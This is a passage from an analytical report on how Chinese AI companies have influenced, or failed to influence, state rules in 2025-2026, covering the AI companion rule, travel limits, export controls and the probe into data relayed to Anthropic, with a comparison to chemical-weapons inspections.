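The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law to be sent to the National People's Congress. The plan for 2025 left it out and referred only to legislative work for the healthy development of AI. MLex reported that general AI legislation returned to the agenda for 2026, but China still has no such law.

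*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, describes three model AI laws that legal scholars have drafted without waiting for the official one. The first two, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, are about 30 pages each. The third, which came from Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages. It sets out principles, prohibits a few uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and leaves the detail to ministries.

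That same month, two articles in state media opposed a comprehensive law. One argued that conditions were "not ripe", and the other that legislation would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The government's reasoning is probably similar. The CAC can issue an administrative measure in three or four months and revise it when the technology changes, whereas a statute would limit its freedom to do so.

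Large AI companies may well have made the same argument in private. They had a reason to, because a general law would shift decisions to the legislature from the standards committees where they have seats. But a law could also help them by replacing several overlapping measures with one set of duties, and it might limit what officials can demand. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, observe that the CAC had to base its companion rule on a collection of other statutes because no AI law existed. The state's preference for flexibility is enough to explain the delay without company lobbying. If the Nanjing approach is adopted, even a new law would leave the detailed terms to the same agencies.

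### Why the CAC turned to AI companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft rule on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person's character and way of talking and interact emotionally with users. The products include virtual girlfriends and boyfriends, imitations of dead relatives and talking toys. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites an estimate that the Chinese market was worth 50 billion yuan in 2025.

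The worries behind the draft came partly from abroad. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy discussions often mentioned a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.AI, and that China had had no highly publicised case of its own. China also has a long record of restricting children's use of video games. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), found that over 20 per cent "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people.

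The state also wanted the industry to grow. In an official commentary released with the draft, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology noted that the State Council's "AI+" policy calls for faster development of companion AI. A rule that severely restricted these products would have contradicted that policy, so regulators had some reason for moderation before any company complained. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the commentary and translates the whole draft.

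### What observers expected

In the best-known prediction, published in the ChinAI newsletter in early January 2026, Jeffrey Ding expected companies to resist parts of the draft and the final version to differ meaningfully from it, as happened with the 2023 measures. Ding's most specific forecast was that a clause requiring training data to reflect "core socialist values" would be "watered down in later versions" because officials would find it so hard to enforce.

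Ding also named the clause on users' conversations as a likely target. The TC260 standard allowed companies to train models on chats unless a user opted out, but Article 15 of the draft would have required each user's separate consent first. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm whose commentary Ding translated, predicted that AI companies would raise concerns collectively. In February, Singer and Sheehan went further than Ding, calling the consent clause a "prime candidate" for softening or removal. They also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict duties to every chatbot in China, although the draft's definition seemed to allow it.

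These forecasts are valuable because they came before the outcome was known. Anyone who looks only at the finished rules can attribute a concession to whichever company liked it.

### The draft and the final text compared

The final text came out on 10 April 2026. The table compares Geopolitechs' translation of the draft with the translation of the final text in its *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Article numbers are in brackets.

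| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like services with emotional interaction (2) | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants, education and research exempt if they don't involve it (2) | Looser |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data and for sensitive personal information (15) | Separate consent for interaction data that is sensitive personal information (16) | Looser |
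| Values in training data | Consistent with core socialist values and reflecting traditional Chinese culture (10) | Lawfully sourced and in line with core socialist values (11) | Slightly looser |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (12) | Banned (14) | Stricter |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent for all minors (12) | Guardian's consent under 14 (14) | Looser |
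| Deleting a minor's chats | Guardian may demand it (14) | Users may delete; guardians not mentioned (16) | Looser |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation (11) | Company takes "necessary intervention measures" (13) | Looser |
| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned (13) | No ban (15) | Looser |
| Major security risks | Restrict the service, keep records and report to regulators (23) | Restrict the service and keep records (24) | Looser |
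| Fines set by the rule itself | None (29) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 where someone's life or health suffers (30) | Stricter |
| Issuing agencies | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police ministry and SAMR | More enforcers, but also a stronger voice for growth |

The change of scope probably matters most. The draft could have covered nearly any chatbot, since most imitate human conversation and will discuss a user's feelings if asked. The rule exempts work assistants, but only as long as they do not offer continuous emotional interaction, and the text does not define when interaction becomes continuous.

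The draft's consent clause covered interaction data "or" sensitive personal information, but the final version covers only interaction data that is also sensitive personal information. The City-Yuwa law firm's Japanese translation (2026) and the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both have this narrower meaning. Companies can therefore keep training on ordinary chats by default.

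China's privacy law already requires separate consent for handling sensitive information, including details of a person's health, religion and finances, so the final clause adds little to existing law. It may still be troublesome for companion apps in particular, because people tell a virtual partner things they wouldn't type into a search engine, and the company has to separate those passages from the rest before training on the data.

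Some of the other concessions are also smaller than they look. The draft required an annual audit of how companies handle minors' data. The final text drops the word "annually" but refers to other state provisions, including the regulation on protecting minors online, which already requires a yearly audit.

The drafters gave up very little on values. They dropped the requirement that training data reflect traditional Chinese culture, which Geopolitechs had described as a major challenge to put into practice, but the data must still meet the requirements of core socialist values. The final text also adds a ban on generating content that runs counter to those values. The 2023 measures already imposed that duty on chatbots, so the ban gave companies no new obligation.

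### How the predictions turned out

Ding correctly predicted that the final version would differ meaningfully and identified consent as a point of conflict. Singer and Sheehan's more exact forecast about consent and their expectation about scope also came true.

Ding's one specific prediction about wording mostly failed. The final text removed the reference to traditional culture, which slightly supports the prediction, but it kept the words Ding had singled out. But the newsletter cited Article 6, while the training data clause was in Article 10. Article 6 of the draft encouraged companies to build "an application ecosystem" consistent with core socialist values, and the final text dropped that phrase. However, the phrase only encouraged companies to act, and Ding's argument about enforcement was plainly about training data.

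The reasoning behind the failed forecast was sensible. Nobody can check billions of sentences for agreement with socialist values, and in 2023 the CAC had retreated from an equally unworkable demand that training data be accurate. The values demand may have stayed because it was already familiar. Companies had been filtering their data and testing their models for politically forbidden content since TC260 set its numerical tests, and they could show an inspector the results. They therefore had much less to fear from a vague clause about values than from a precise one about consent. Deleting the party's values from a published rule would also have been awkward for the CAC, whatever the practical effect.

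None of the forecasts mentioned the ban on virtual partners for minors or the new fines. Observers looking for signs of company resistance were good at predicting where the text would become looser, but paid less attention to where it might become stricter.

Correctly predicting that the rules would soften also does not show that companies caused the change. If the CAC habitually publishes a demanding draft and then retreats, anyone who knew what happened in 2023 could have predicted another retreat without knowing the reason. Lobbying, expert criticism and the leadership's wish for growth all pushed toward much the same result.

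### Whose objections made the difference

The AI companies' comments on the draft are not public. The nearest substitute is the Geopolitechs blog, which Ding says is written by an analyst at a large Chinese technology company. Its author objected that hardly any users would consent if asked separately, so companies would lose one of their best sources of training data.

It also objected to the treatment of teenagers. The draft required a guardian's consent for everyone under 18, while China's privacy law gives special protection to the data of children under 14. The example given was a 16-year-old who had confided in a virtual companion for years, and whose parents could have the whole history deleted with one email. The final text lowers the age for consent to 14 and no longer mentions a guardian's right to have chats deleted.

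This is closer to evidence of company influence than most of the 2023 record. An analyst inside the industry published the objections soon after the draft appeared, and the drafters changed the text on each point. But the analyst was writing a blog, not submitting a company's position, and any privacy lawyer could have noticed the mismatch between 14 and 18. The drafters also added a restriction much stricter than the one the analyst had criticized, and the same 16-year-old is no longer allowed to have a virtual partner at all.

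The consent rule is the most persuasive case of company influence. Companies could have obeyed it by asking every user for consent and accepting the answer, whereas they could not have met the 2023 duty to make content accurate. The draft rule was expensive for companies but workable, and privacy-minded users might have welcomed it. So somebody had to persuade the CAC that the cost was too high, and AI companies had the strongest motive and the best figures on that cost.

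Companies may not have needed to push hard. Singer and Sheehan thought CAC officials presumably already knew that the clause would damage China's competitiveness. The draft also contradicted a standard, in force for less than two months, from the CAC's own technical committee. Once TC260 accepted training by default, nearly every consumer AI product in China was built around it, and a later rule could not reverse it without disrupting them all. If companies helped get that default into the standard, their influence may have been greatest there, well before the argument over companions began.

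Expert advice explains the removal of the requirement that a human take over conversations about suicide at least as well as company objections do. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Companies objected instead to the cost of keeping enough trained staff available for services with millions of users. AI Safety China, which had expected the requirement to be dropped, attributes its removal to the difficulty of applying it at scale.

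The final text also shows the ministries' influence. As in 2023, the CAC drafted alone and the NDRC signed second. The final text adds passages supporting chips, algorithms and technical standards, and the title of its second chapter, once "Service Standards" in the English translation, now includes "promotion". These additions suit the NDRC and MIIT. SAMR, which had not signed the 2023 measures, signed this time, as did the police ministry. Five agencies signed, compared with seven in 2023, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much a rule has softened.

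### Where companies win and where they lose

In both the 2023 measures and the companion rule, the CAC narrowed the rule's scope, replaced rigid procedures with a duty to take suitable steps, and protected companies' access to users' conversations, but kept its demands on political content. Companies seem to have the most success against clauses that are specific and costly and would slow an industry the leadership wants. They have little success against clauses that protect the party's ideology.

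Companies also lose on rules about children. The 2023 measures kept their protection against addiction only for minors, and in 2026 the agencies banned an entire kind of product for them. The ban may have cost the industry fairly little revenue, since one forecast reported by Just Security puts people aged 18 to 24 at about 65 per cent of the companion market by 2027. But a company is unlikely to argue in public for the right to sell virtual girlfriends to minors, so the lack of visible resistance proves little.

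Fines fit the comparison less well. The agencies removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan in 2023 and added one of up to 200,000 yuan in 2026. The 2026 text also allows regulators to stop a service from registering new users, which could do far more damage to a growing app than either fine.

AI rules can also become stricter between draft and final version. In the spring of 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics reviews for AI research. Under the draft, universities, research institutes and companies were to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualification. The measures came out within weeks of the companion rule, under the same leaders and in the same economy, so a general wish for growth can't explain both results by itself. The content of each clause, and who would have to pay for it, must also matter.

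### After the rule took effect

The companies acted cautiously despite their gains in the rule's text. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao shut down its user-made personas on 30 June 2026, and in early July ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen said they would do the same around 15 July, when the rule took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Some users had only ten days to part with a character they had talked to daily for two years, and others lost imitations of dead relatives.

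The rule did not order these closures, and adults may still have virtual partners if the company meets the safety duties. All three companies removed the features that most obviously fell within the rule, apparently to keep their general assistants outside it. The narrower scope helped them, since removing the personas might not have been enough under the December draft. But the phrase "continuous emotional interaction" was vague enough that they gave up a popular feature rather than test what it covered.

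ByteDance stayed in the business by directing Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rule took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification. The app's mode for minors offers only four characters: three teachers and a homework helper. Many smaller companion apps kept running. The largest companies had gained the most from the narrower scope and were also the quickest to comply, perhaps because they had the most to lose from a dispute with the CAC.

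The next argument will be over the definition of emotional interaction, and TC260 will probably have to settle it. By February 2026 the committee had called for proposals for a standard to accompany the rule. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, suggested three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it responds in a "structured empathetic style". A conversation that met any two would count as emotional interaction. Under that definition, a general assistant that detected a user's distress and adjusted its tone could fall under the rule during that conversation, even if its maker never intended it as a companion.

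## What the state demanded of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The rules on chatbots and AI companions mainly govern what products may tell Chinese users. From early 2025, officials also began to treat the leading AI developers as national security assets. Officials took an interest in who invested in these companies, where their engineers travelled, whose chips they bought, and what technology and data left the country. A treaty on AI inspections would also be a national security matter. Officials gave many of the new instructions privately, without publishing drafts for comment, so much of the evidence comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

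### Xi's symposium for entrepreneurs

On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium in Beijing for the heads of private companies. Jack Ma, whom the authorities had sidelined after stopping Ant's share sale, attended alongside younger founders such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Liang had also attended a consultative forum with Premier Li Qiang in January.

Singer and Sheehan argue that this kind of attention can bring AI developers state money and a chance to influence the most important policymakers directly. But under their theory of a policy cycle, DeepSeek's success also made tighter control more likely.

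The public record of the symposium contains little sign of company influence. State media named six entrepreneurs who spoke, and neither Ma nor Liang was among them. According to *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026), Xi told the audience that private companies must "unify thinking and action" with the party's view of events at home and abroad. A week later, Alibaba announced it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years.

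In April 2025 China adopted a Private Economy Promotion Law, which many observers saw as a retreat from the crackdown. Companies had reason to welcome the law, but it can't have originated at the symposium, because the government had published a draft in October 2024. The founders may have raised AI policy privately at the symposium, and a complaint there could have reached Xi without going through a ministry, but no published account links a later change in AI policy to such a complaint.

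### DeepSeek's investors and staff

By July 2025 the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Singer and Sheehan, who take this from press reports, add that officials had told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff. Some employees had reportedly surrendered their passports because they knew things the state might classify as secret.

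It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek opposed. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had funded it from trading profits, so it depended less on outside investors than most start-ups did. It may even have welcomed the instruction to headhunters, which made it harder for rivals to poach its engineers. The loss of passports harmed employees and probably made recruitment harder, but DeepSeek has not said publicly whether it asked for any of these measures or tried to prevent them.

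The travel limits later spread. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad, according to *愈管愈寬！* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The restrictions were not a blanket ban, and a second Newtalk article (2026) notes that it was unclear whether they applied to every family in the same position.

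Public law partly supports these reports. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 allows officials to stop citizens who have broken export control or technology trade rules from leaving the country, if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This shows that the government regards travel by technical staff as a security matter. But the reported approvals also cover people who have broken no rule, and the only evidence for that is Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

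Businesses were worried about the regulation, especially because it was unclear how officials would apply it, according to a Kyodo report carried by the Thai site RYT9 (2026). The regulation could also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. Bloomberg, as quoted by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), suggested that ambitious specialists might now leave China early in their careers, before they became important enough to need permission. If so, Chinese companies would lose some of the talent the policy was meant to keep. Companies presumably made this argument to officials, but the restrictions still widened.

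### The cancelled sale of Manus

The best-documented conflict between a company and the state in this period involved Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least 2 billion dollars. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese current affairs magazine Nanfengchuang.

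Manus wanted to sell itself to an American buyer and had already gone to considerable trouble to get out of Beijing's reach. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was once again an independent company. The NDRC announced its decision publicly, so this case doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

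The NDRC's role in this matters because its growing influence in 2023 had seemed to help AI companies. But lighter obligations for chatbots encourage growth in China, whereas this sale would have moved the technology and future profits to California.

### Pressure over Nvidia chips

Companies and officials also disagreed about chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the CAC published no such instruction. But the companies fairly clearly wanted the chip, since they were testing and ordering it.

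The government wanted AI companies to support Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, even if that made training models slower or more expensive for a time. It could partly compensate them with subsidies. Nye and Sun report that in 2025 Shanghai offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers for computing power, and Shenzhen gave more than 40 companies nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for training models. Such vouchers help small developers most and do little for ByteDance, which needs far more computing power than a city can give away.

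The guidance's effect on companies is hard to judge because American export controls were pushing them in the same direction. In January 2025 the United States put the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its trade blacklist. Zhipu then trained an image model entirely on Huawei processors. DeepSeek gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to its V4 model, ahead of American chip companies. Either decision could reflect official pressure, a precaution against losing access to Nvidia's chips, or both.

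### User data that may have reached Anthropic

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly relaying customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges. More than 151 million came from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot and over 12 million from DeepSeek (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests came from 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days.

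If the accusation is right, the companies wanted to use Claude's answers to improve their own models. But each relayed request also carried a Chinese user's words to an American company. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that some requests contained information about military facilities.

Less than two weeks later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating. It had summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff because they feared that military, police and business data had leaked. As of 22 September, the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

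The evidence for the investigation is weaker than the number of articles about it suggests. Most repeat The Information's story, which relied on people with knowledge of the matter, and neither company had commented publicly. Anthropic's accusations are separate, and Anthropic is a competitor that wants to stop the practice. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI companies began to audit themselves after the news, which, if true, suggests they thought the risk was real.

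Alibaba accounted for most of the exchanges, but the CAC did not focus on it. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, attributed this to Anthropic's report, which contained specific examples of user data involving DeepSeek and Moonshot. An official worried about leaked secrets would naturally start with those cases. This is a simpler explanation than Alibaba's size or connections protecting it.

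No source describes DeepSeek or Moonshot negotiating over the scope of the inquiry. The 2023 measures required them to assist inspectors, which left them little legal basis for refusing. The episode also shows that Chinese officials can quickly gain access to a leading AI company when they suspect that secrets have gone abroad.

### Beijing's defence of distillation

At almost the same time, the commerce ministry was defending these companies. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state newspaper *Global Times*, says that a ministry spokesperson responded the next day by calling distillation a common and neutral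 technique that American developers also used. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

The ministry's defence and the CAC's investigation do not conflict. The ministry had no objection to companies collecting answers from American models, because those answers help China catch up. The CAC's job is to keep Chinese users' secrets from being sent to American models. A company that relied on the ministry's statement could still have been in serious trouble with the CAC.

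The companies clearly benefited from the ministry's support, because they wanted to avoid American sanctions and a threat of retaliation makes sanctions riskier for Washington. The ministry was still opposing such sanctions in October, according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). But the ministry could not make Anthropic or OpenAI serve Chinese customers.

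The ministry would probably have offered this defence without the companies' request or help. The American agencies had suggested that the Chinese government might have known about the distillation, so the accusation was aimed partly at Beijing. Chinese officials also object to nearly every American restriction on Chinese technology. The companies may still have supplied some of the arguments. In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and Chinese developers would have been the most likely to notice.

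### The draft export controls

It is less clear how much companies influence export controls. In June and early July 2026 the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. NDRC officials also attended. The participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. Officials also raised the possibility of making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups.

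The companies had a lot to lose. Most Chinese developers release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and this had won them users around the world. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) said the limits would upend the strategy that had made Chinese AI companies global players.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that was much more lenient towards the companies. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. For other large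 models, exporters would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions, which Nanfengchuang lists as at least 10²⁶ operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the world's top ten.

Several companies already have models above these thresholds, but the exemptions protect most of their current business. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The table uses Nanfengchuang's assessment of four models.

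| Model | Developer | Threshold it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Top ten in the world | Exempt because fully open |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed, so the exemption for public technology does not apply |

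Baidu could still sell foreigners access to ERNIE 5.0 through an app or programming interface. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own machines. It would also need one to license its core technology abroad or sell it to a foreign company, as Manus had tried to do.

The exemption for public technology protects future models less than those already released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, so these exports would still need a licence. If the final rules require one before a company publishes the weights of a new frontier model, officials could block the release, though they can't recall models that are already out. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and companies had to register certain transfers in the meantime.

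### Who wanted the exemptions

The sequence of events is some evidence that companies influenced the policy. Officials discussed restricting foreign access to top models, including open ones, with three companies that depended on that access. Three months later, the draft did not restrict the kinds of access these companies needed most. The CAC's draft rules were softened in a similar way, but here the companies seem to have been consulted before any text was published. Comparing the October draft with the final catalogue would therefore miss the stage at which the companies may have had the most influence.

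But the July discussions were at an early stage, and two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials may have been listing options without favouring the strictest one. Export control law also commonly exempts published technology, because there is little point in controlling a file that anyone can download. The ministry said it had followed international practice, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

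The leadership had its own reasons to protect open models. The government's annual work report in March 2026 promised support for open-source AI communities, and Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Banning foreign access to Chinese models a few months later would have contradicted both. The distinction between using a model and owning its technology also suits the state, because selling access earns money abroad while keeping the model under Chinese control.

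Scholars may also have contributed to the October draft. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed simple filings for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and either a ban on releasing the most sensitive models or a limit to domestic use. The October draft also distinguishes between degrees of sensitivity. But the experts would have allowed the state to block some releases, which a company with an open-weight strategy would be very unlikely to request.

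All this makes it likely that the state would have exempted existing open models and access through apps even if the companies had said nothing. The promise of simplified licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas is more likely to reflect company influence. Alibaba and ByteDance operate such centres, so they know which transfers between a Chinese laboratory and a foreign data centre happen every week. Officials tend to make narrow, practical concessions like this once somebody has explained the problem. However, the ministry may have thought of it without the companies' help, since it also wants Chinese cloud companies to expand abroad.

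The catalogue's history is a reason for caution about attributing changes in it to lobbying. In August 2020, during a confrontation with Washington and three weeks after an executive order by President Trump, the commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. In December 2022 it proposed relaxing some of the AI entries, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. By then the crackdown on technology companies had begun to ease. A change in the political climate could explain both decisions.

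### Companies that move before they are told

Nye and Sun argue that companies and the state increasingly want the same things, which weakens the assumption behind counting these wins and losses. In their view, companies now practise "proactive alignment", adapting their products, spending and public statements to the party's goals before anyone orders them to. Older companies learned to do this from the crackdown, while newer ones such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are "policy-native", meaning they were built around state priorities from the beginning. The state can reward these companies because it controls computing subsidies, government contracts and regulatory approval.

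The state also demanded public statements from AI companies. At the annual session of the legislature and its advisory body in March 2026, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 submitted proposals that closely followed the state's list of technological bottlenecks. Nye and Sun call this *biaotai*, a declaration of one's political position. If the government later adopts such a proposal, it may look like successful lobbying even though the executive was repeating what officials had already announced.

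Influence can also be mistaken for alignment. DeepSeek released its models under a very permissive open-source licence, well beyond what any policy document required. When the government promised support for open-source communities in 2026, Nye and Sun say, it "merely formalized" a direction that DeepSeek had already taken. They treat this as alignment, but it could equally be influence. If the government would not have embraced open models without DeepSeek's success, the company changed national policy, perhaps without lobbying for it. The available evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek or the government led.

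Proactive alignment also removes the disagreements that make influence visible. A company that drops a product because it expects officials to object leaves no draft, complaint or concession behind. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off chatbot personas before the companion rule took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), but that rule had a published text. If officials never issue the expected order, an outsider may see a company that gets its way on everything and have no way to know what it gave up.

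Nye and Sun probably exaggerate when they write that alignment is now the companies' primary objective and that profit follows. Many of their examples also made commercial sense. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent, and its managers said they couldn't install AI servers fast enough to meet demand. Zhipu had few alternatives to Huawei after the United States blacklisted it. High-Flyer began buying advanced chips in 2019, when a hedge fund could use them for trading. ByteDance kept control of TikTok's algorithm when it gave up majority ownership of the American business. This was closer to ordinary compliance, because China's export rules already restricted the transfer of such technology.

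Companies that defied the state's priorities are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. Manus moved to Singapore and tried to sell itself to Meta. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Chinese users' requests to an American company because its model gave better answers. DeepSeek, supposedly a model of alignment with the state, allegedly took this risk a year after some of its staff had reportedly given up their passports to protect state secrets.

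Cases where alignment costs a company money would test the thesis more fairly. If a developer could freely buy Nvidia chips but chose slower Chinese ones without official pressure, that would be strong evidence for the thesis. ByteDance and Alibaba, however, were reportedly testing and ordering Nvidia's chips until the CAC told them to stop.

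## When foreign inspectors came to Chinese companies: chemical plants and audit files

The officials who questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026 worked for the Chinese state. Beijing has more reason to be wary of foreign inspectors, but it has admitted them too. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s, and since 2022 American officials have read the files of accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Both kinds of inspection might have exposed company secrets, so companies had good reason to care about the terms of access.

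### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. It also covers civilian industry, because some ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. One ingredient of mustard gas also goes into ink. Each government declares the plants on its territory that make or use certain chemicals, and updates the declaration every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then inspects some of these plants.

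Most industry inspections are routine, meaning they are scheduled visits to declared sites and involve no accusation of cheating. A member country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, called governments' acceptance of challenge inspections perhaps the most notable achievement of the treaty's early days.

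An inspector looking for traces of a nerve agent may come across a secret manufacturing process or a list of customers. The treaty's managed access rules let inspectors check a site while the host protects secrets unrelated to the treaty. In a challenge inspection, for instance, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make a reasonable effort to show the inspectors in some other way that what it has hidden does not break the treaty.

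### China's record under the treaty

Inspectors at a Chinese plant deal with state officials as well as the plant's managers, because officials coordinate the reception for every visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a national implementation office inside MIIT, the ministry that also handles industrial uses of AI. Provinces have their own implementation bodies, and regions with a large chemical industry also have city and county offices.

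China's foreign ministry counted 260 inspections by June 2011 and 710 by March 2025. According to a November 2025 government document published by China Daily, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. Many of the rest concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. In 2016, for example, 11 of the 39 inspections concerned these weapons.

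These are Chinese figures, but the OPCW keeps its own records, so Beijing would gain little by inflating them. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. According to a Chinese paper published by the OPCW (2023), China has more declared and inspected industrial facilities than any other member. A high total also shows only that inspectors got in, not that they saw everything they wanted to see.

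China submitted that paper, a position paper on industry verification, to the treaty's review conference in April 2023. The government later said the paper was meant to make implementation "more reasonable and more efficient". China has the most inspections of any country, so it has an interest in how the OPCW distributes them, as do the plants that have to prepare for them. The plants may well have complained to MIIT about the burden, but the government had enough reason of its own to raise the subject.

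### Whether chemical companies helped write the terms

The American chemical industry openly helped design the inspections. FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* reports that Fred Webber, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators "We helped develop the protocols" for inspections and record-keeping, and said the industry had tested them repeatedly. Webber was urging the Senate to ratify the treaty, so he had reason to stress how well it protected trade secrets. But the association's members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, and they would have noticed if the treaty left their secrets unprotected.

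No comparable record of Chinese companies' part in the negotiations is readily available, but that is only weak evidence that they had none. Most of China's chemical companies belonged to the state at the time, so a plant manager who worried about inspectors could have told the ministry in charge, and the complaint would have become part of the government's position. China also had no public hearings at which an industry leader could claim credit for writing the protocols. Guides written at the time are little help. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, from a project that the United Nations' disarmament research institute began in 1989, was meant to explain the positions of national delegations, so it could easily have missed what happened inside their governments.

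Whatever they thought of inspectors, Chinese chemical exporters had one reason to want their country in the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. But the best-documented Chinese interest is the state's own. Japan has to destroy the weapons it abandoned, and in a statement to the OPCW's executive council, China (2026) called for stronger monitoring and verification of that work. A government that wants this work inspected can hardly object to inspection in principle.

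The chemical record therefore shows that Beijing will let international inspectors into hundreds of ordinary businesses under rules that apply to every member. It doesn't show whether Beijing would have accepted different rules if the businesses had asked. The audit dispute is more useful here because many of the companies were private, they had much to lose, and both governments publicly changed their positions.

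### The fight over audit files

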